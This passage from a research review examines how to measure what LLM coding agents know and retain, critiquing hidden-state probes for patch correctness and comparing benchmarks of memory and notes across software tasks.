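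The researchers then trained probes to predict the state of the program several steps later. For Laguna, the AUC for passing all tests fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps later on Verified, and from about 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro. It then levelled off at roughly 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro, up to the limit of 50 steps. The researchers call the distance over which the probes can predict the "latent programming horizon" and put it at about 25 steps. They interpret it as the model representing programs it has yet to write. But an AUC of 0.55 is a faint signal, because it means the probe ranks a random passing program above a random failing one only 55 times in 100.

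### What else a probe could be detecting

A probe could do well on these labels just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Everything before the first edit has the label of the original, faulty program, and the label can change only when the agent makes an edit. If half of the recorded hidden states came before the first edit, and the program were correct in half of the others, a probe that detected only whether an edit had occurred would have an AUC of 0.83. The real proportions will differ, but the median Qwen run on Verified contains a single edit, so in a typical run the label could change only once. The same problem affects the predictions of later states, since a probe that detects how far a run has progressed can partly predict whether an edit will soon follow.

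Task difficulty is another possible explanation. If a hidden state reflects that a task is easy, a probe can predict success without any information about the program. Ge and colleagues predicted outcomes on unseen Verified tasks with an AUC of 0.841, using no information from the run. Stanford's AIMS lab reached 0.941 for 134 agents on known tasks, using only the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties. These figures are not directly comparable with the probe's, because they partly reflect differences between strong and weak agents. But they show how well outcomes can be predicted without knowing what happened in a run.

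A task's difficulty also affects how the run unfolds. In the Verified trajectories that Balepur and colleagues examined, agents that made more calls to read and analyse code were less likely to succeed. The correlation was weak (−0.20) but slightly stronger than that for lines edited (−0.16). A hidden state could easily encode that a search has been long, which would help a probe predict failure. The faint signal that remains 50 steps ahead would also fit a property that stays constant throughout a task, such as its difficulty.

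Silva and colleagues cite Di Cicco's *Code correctness signals in LLM hidden states* (2026), which found that a probe could predict whether code would be correct before the model had written it. At that point, the probe can detect only something about the problem or the model's prospects of solving it. Longer problems may also be harder, so prompt length is a useful control. If length alone predicts success as well as the probe does, the probe gives no evidence of deeper knowledge. Silva and colleagues do not control for length or difficulty.

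Even if a hidden state contains information about whether the program is correct, the agent may not use it. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this: "Decodability is not causality." To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers could alter the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with correctness and see whether the agent's next edit changes. Sonnet's unnecessary edits show that an agent may not act even on knowledge it has put into words.

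The labels also come from the benchmark's tests, which have gaps and excessive requirements. A probe for passing tests is therefore quite different from a probe for task knowledge, which would need labels for things like the cause of the fault.

The gap between the probes' AUC of 0.83 and the 53% accuracy in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment does not establish that models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than their verdicts do. The scales are comparable, since a reviewer who gives only yes-or-no verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong programs has an AUC equal to its accuracy. But the reviewers had to distinguish two versions of the same request, while the probe could benefit from differences between easy and hard tasks and between early and late stages of a run. A fairer test would compare a passing and a failing run of the same model on the same task, using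 only hidden states from after the first edit. Silva and colleagues' data, with up to ten runs per task, would allow this. An AUC well above 0.5 would then be much better evidence that the model represents whether its own patch is right.

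## Whether what was learned carries over to later tasks

If an agent learned something about a project during a run, that knowledge should help the next time it works there. A developer who has traced one fault through Django's form code will usually fix the next one in that code faster. A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone passes on a record, such as the full trajectory, a summary or the agent's own notes. Researchers can give the record to one copy of a model, withhold it from another, and compare how the two do on a retry or on a new issue in the same repository.

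### A fair comparison

Both copies of the agent need the same scaffold, starting code and budget. They also have the same prior knowledge, so a difference in their resolve rates must come from the record or from chance. In *SWE-Bench-CL*, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) proposed an early version of this test, with Verified issues in date order. Before a retry, the evaluator also has to undo the agent's earlier edits. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) does this by restoring the original repository and keeping only the history of the attempts.

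Above all, the record given to the agent must not contain the answer. The record of a successful run includes its patch, which the agent could copy when retrying the same issue. Using a different issue reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a summary of Claude Sonnet 4.5's run on an earlier, related issue. Sonnet's resolve rate rose from 19.7% to 23.4%, or 14 more tasks out of 376. But for at least 113 of the 376 tasks, the developers had fixed both issues in the same pull request, so the summary may describe part of the later fix.

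In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only earlier pull requests, removed those that gave away the later solution, and blocked web access. When their agent could use the web, it resolved 93.3% of 344 Verified tasks without any record, which left little room for a record to improve the result. It resolved 73.2% with access blocked.

Even then, extra text of any kind might change how an agent works, so a third copy of the model should receive irrelevant text or a record from another project. If that helps just as much, the benefit comes from general advice or from the extra text itself, and is not evidence of knowledge of the project.

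### Successive bugs in one project

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, assembled 100 chains of three to five bugs, 304 in all, from 54 Python projects. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code. As in BOBA-Bench and Multi-step SWE, the agent has to build on its own earlier code. Seven models attempted the chains in three modes:

- **Correct code:** each bug starts from the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs, with a fresh conversation.
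- **Own code:** each bug starts from whatever the agent's earlier patches left behind, with a fresh conversation.
- **Own code and history:** the same, but the agent also keeps its conversation from the earlier bugs.

The researchers also varied what happens when a conversation grows long. The table shows the share of bugs fixed, averaged over the seven models.

| Handling of the conversation | Correct code | Own code | Own code and history |
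|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full transcript | 61.3% | 40.8% | 39.5% |
| Summarise older messages | 62.4% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Leave viewing and editing to helper agents | 53.2% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Average | 58.9% | 36.5% | 36.9% |

Keeping the history made almost no difference on average. When the history carries over from earlier bugs, full transcripts and summaries differ by less than a point. Jin and colleagues conclude that transcripts hold up better than summaries because the drop from the first column to the second is 33% with transcripts and 40% with summaries. But in both columns the conversation restarts at every bug, so the summaries cover only the current bug.

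GPT-5.5 was the exception, rising from 42.2% to 46.8% with its history. Its gain was largest on the third bug of a chain (28.2% to 37.8%), as one would expect if the history held useful knowledge. Oddly, GPT-5.5 gained only with summaries or helper agents and lost 1.6 points with the full transcript, even though the transcript contains the most information about earlier bugs.

The other models may also have learned something that did not raise their scores, because their earlier patches had damaged the code. With either a full transcript or a fresh conversation, agents failed 663 times in total on the second or third bug of a chain. In 318 of those cases (48%), the same model fixed the bug when it started from correct code. In the project MONAI, for example, an agent changed only the two files that an issue named, while the developers had changed five. A later test then failed even though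 the agent had edited the right file correctly. Remembering earlier work does not repair such damage, so a cleaner test would combine the agent's history with correct code, which none of the three modes does.

### Useful notes and harmful notes

MemDev-Bench comes closer to this because every task starts from the project's real code. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, worked through earlier tasks from the same repository. Five memory systems (programs that store and retrieve notes) then supplied what they had saved from those tasks.

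On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it resolved 35.3% in new runs without notes and 39.9% with notes from related tasks. This modest gain is a net result, since 11.7% of attempts changed from failing to passing with the notes and 7.1% changed from passing to failing. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance, because repeated runs differ anyway. But Chen, Liu and colleagues also read the failed trajectories and found 115 in which a note had visibly misled the agent. Most often, the agent had learned a fix from an earlier task without learning when it applies, and used it on the wrong component or at the wrong stage.

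Carried-over knowledge might also save work without changing the result. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which runs agents through 19 issues from two projects, predicts that the main benefit will be fewer commands per issue. In MemDev-Bench, agents that received the raw trajectories of earlier tasks took about 34% fewer steps than agents without a record, and searched and read less. This suggests they reused information about the code from the earlier runs.

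However, fewer steps are weak evidence without a control. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested several models on 111 tasks with and without notes, and also gave three of them a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software. The passage cut GLM-5's average run from 77 steps to 69 but did not improve its resolve rate.

*VibeMemBench* also shows that poor notes can keep useful experience from helping on later tasks. The benchmark includes only tasks for which a short lesson from an earlier task in the same repository had helped a reference model. When five other models received these lessons, four improved by 1.1 to 4.5 points and one stayed the same, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Four existing memory systems then produced notes from the same project histories. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the model did no better with the notes than without memory.

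The main problem was how the memory systems wrote their notes. In 69% of the cases where a model did worse with notes, the system had reached the relevant history but had either left out the detail needed for the fix or left it buried in raw transcript. On one task from the networking library aiohttp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed all four runs without notes but failed all four with a 334-line record that was mostly about another issue. A one-line note from another system did no harm. The comparison with the short lessons is somewhat unfair to the memory systems, because the model that wrote the lessons had seen the later issue.

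A record may also fail to help because the agent already knows enough. In *VibeMemBench*, the same note often helped the model that was weaker on a task and harmed the stronger one. *REM* (2026) also reports that stored experience helped mid-level agents but lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks that depend on the earlier experience. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents without that experience succeeded on only 3% to 10% of the final tasks. Valid experience made success far more likely, but much of the gain disappeared when the experience was out of date.

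### Remembering a diagnosis within one run

Agents can also lose knowledge during a single run. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents PMCoder, which is designed to prevent this. Its planner tracks whether the agent is exploring, forming a hypothesis, editing or checking. Its episodic memory stores what the agent has seen and tried, and retrieves entries that suit the current phase. Repeated failures recorded in memory can also make the planner change its approach.

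With Qwen3-Coder-30B and the same scaffold and step limit, PMCoder raised the number of Verified tasks resolved from 142.3 to 167.3 out of 500. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Configuration | Tasks resolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither planning nor memory | 142.3 | |
| Planning only | 148.7 | 6.3 |
| Memory only | 150.7 | 8.3 |
| Planning and memory | 167.3 | 25.0 |

Memory alone accounts for 8.3 of the 25 additional tasks, or a third of the gain. It accounts for 18.7 when added to an agent that already has the planner. The difference of about ten tasks comes from memory and the planner working together, so crediting all 25 to memory would be wrong.

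In one task, a Django issue, calling `flush()` on an output wrapper did nothing. Agents with and without PMCoder both found the cause. The ordinary agent later decided that it "cannot modify the core Django classes" and patched an unrelated file. The PMCoder agent briefly corrupted the right file, restored it, received its earlier diagnosis from memory, and added the missing method. The PMCoder agent solved this task in two of three runs, and the ordinary agent in none.

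Both agents had learned the same thing here, but only one still acted on it when it wrote its final patch. PMCoder also gave up or submitted an empty patch in only 2.7% of runs, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary agent, and ran out of context half as often, which fits this explanation. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from a higher s, the chance that an agent passes when it has the knowledge, rather than from the agent learning more.

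Some of the gain also came from better feedback. When a task had a script that reproduced the bug, PMCoder reran it after edits and gave the agent the result. In one pair of runs, PMCoder gained 19 tasks among the 185 that had such a script and only 12 among the other 315. Its runs were slightly longer, averaging 52 steps compared with 47.

Changing an agent's notes partway through a run tests more directly whether their content matters. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) paused runs in four environments and altered the agent's saved notes. Erasing them lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points. Replacing them with notes from another task lowered it by 11.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the notes' task-specific content. However, *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no measurable difference when it reminded a small Gemma 4 agent of its last finding.

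### Lessons that carry over to other repositories

Guo and colleagues designed XRepoSkill to learn lessons that do not depend on any one project. They compared passing and failing attempts at the same issue, using public trajectories from 12 models on the Verified tasks. A language model turned the differences into rules, such as "run the failing test before editing any file". A program then checked whether, on the same issue, other attempts that followed a rule passed more often than attempts that did not. They kept only rules that recurred in at least two repositories, and the language model removed project-specific names.

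XRepoSkill gave the agent the rules that seemed relevant to each new issue. None of the test repositories had appeared in the training trajectories. Averaged over three models, the resolve rate rose from 47.8% to 53.8% on 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and from 33.9% to 44.2% on DeepSWE. Extra spending is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since the cost per issue rose only from $0.09 to $0.11 on SWE-Bench Pro and from $0.22 to $0.25 on DeepSWE. The rules came only from Python projects, but XRepoSkill also did better than rival methods on Go tasks in both benchmarks.

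In one DeepSWE experiment, the agent resolved more tasks with selected rules (58.4%) than with all of them (48.7%).

The rules contain no facts about the new repository, so they cannot supply its task knowledge. But they can help an agent acquire that knowledge, for instance by having it reproduce the fault before editing, and they can help it check a fix. If general advice like XRepoSkill's can add six to ten points, then in tests of what an agent learned about a project, notes from that project are evidence of project knowledge only when they help more than general advice does.

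*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents doing research tasks with their own notes from earlier tasks in the same series, with notes from an unrelated series, and with no notes. For Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the unrelated notes helped about as much as the relevant ones.

### A success after five failed attempts

Failed attempts can hold useful information too. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes schemars-304, an issue in a Rust library. In five independent attempts, all of which failed, the agent added an entry to a list of keywords, went back to reading code, and never tested the edit.

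A separate program analysed these failures and checked new attempts for the same pattern. In one new attempt, the agent again edited the code and returned to reading. The program prompted it to propose several next steps and briefly tried two of them from the same point. One continued reading, and the other ran the relevant tests, which passed. The program kept the second, and the agent then produced a patch that resolved the issue. Four of the five new attempts succeeded.

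The agent never saw the record of the earlier failures, so the case does not show that it remembered anything. The record showed where attempts tended to go wrong. This information was more about the agent's habits than about the cause of the fault, but it was still useful on a retry.

The extra trials could have helped even without the history, and Li, Yu and colleagues tested this on 300 issues with five attempts each. Of the 1,500 attempts, 292 succeeded with ordinary sampling, 329 with the new procedure but no history, and 345 with both, so most of the improvement came from the procedure. On issues where all earlier attempts had failed, using the history added only three successful attempts and one solved issue overall, which makes the success on schemars-304 unusual.

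Simply trying again often repeats the same work. When the researchers compared pairs of failed attempts at the same issue, an average of 84% of the files changed in either attempt were changed in both.

### Scoring knowledge and progress separately

All of these tests infer knowledge from later performance, which also depends on whether the agent uses what it knows. Yu and Tian (2026), in *AstronautBench*, measure the two separately. Their agents explore the video game *Outer Wilds*, in which a small solar system resets about every 22 minutes. Only the player's knowledge survives, and many places are accessible only to a player who has learned how or when to enter them. After each of eight rounds, Yu and Tian record three things:

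- **Progress:** how many places the agent has reached and how many of the game's "rumor facts" it has revealed.
- **Knowledge:** how many of 164 questions about the game's world it answers correctly.
- **Evidence:** whether the agent can support each correct answer by citing frames and a position from its own play.

A model may have read about the game in training, so the evidence check helps separate newly acquired knowledge from prior knowledge. Two language models judged the answers.

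An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol answered 14.6% of the questions correctly after the first round and 26.8% after the eighth. But its own evidence supported only 59% to 68% of the correct answers after round eight, depending on the judge. It found no new rumor facts after round three but kept reaching new places, so someone who looked only at the rumor facts would conclude that it had stopped learning.

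Of the 21 answers that became correct after round three, 12 cited only evidence from earlier rounds. The agent may have made better use of old observations, or it may have known some of these answers earlier without giving them. Yu and Tian also note that citing suitable evidence does not prove that the agent based its answer on it. They ran each condition only once, so the figures are not reliable estimates of how the models generally perform.

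The design would suit a series of issues in one repository, although exploring a game is very different from repairing code. After each issue, the agent would answer the same questions about the project and cite the lines or command output that support its answers. The hidden tests would measure its patches separately, so an agent that failed an issue could still get credit for what it had learned about the code.
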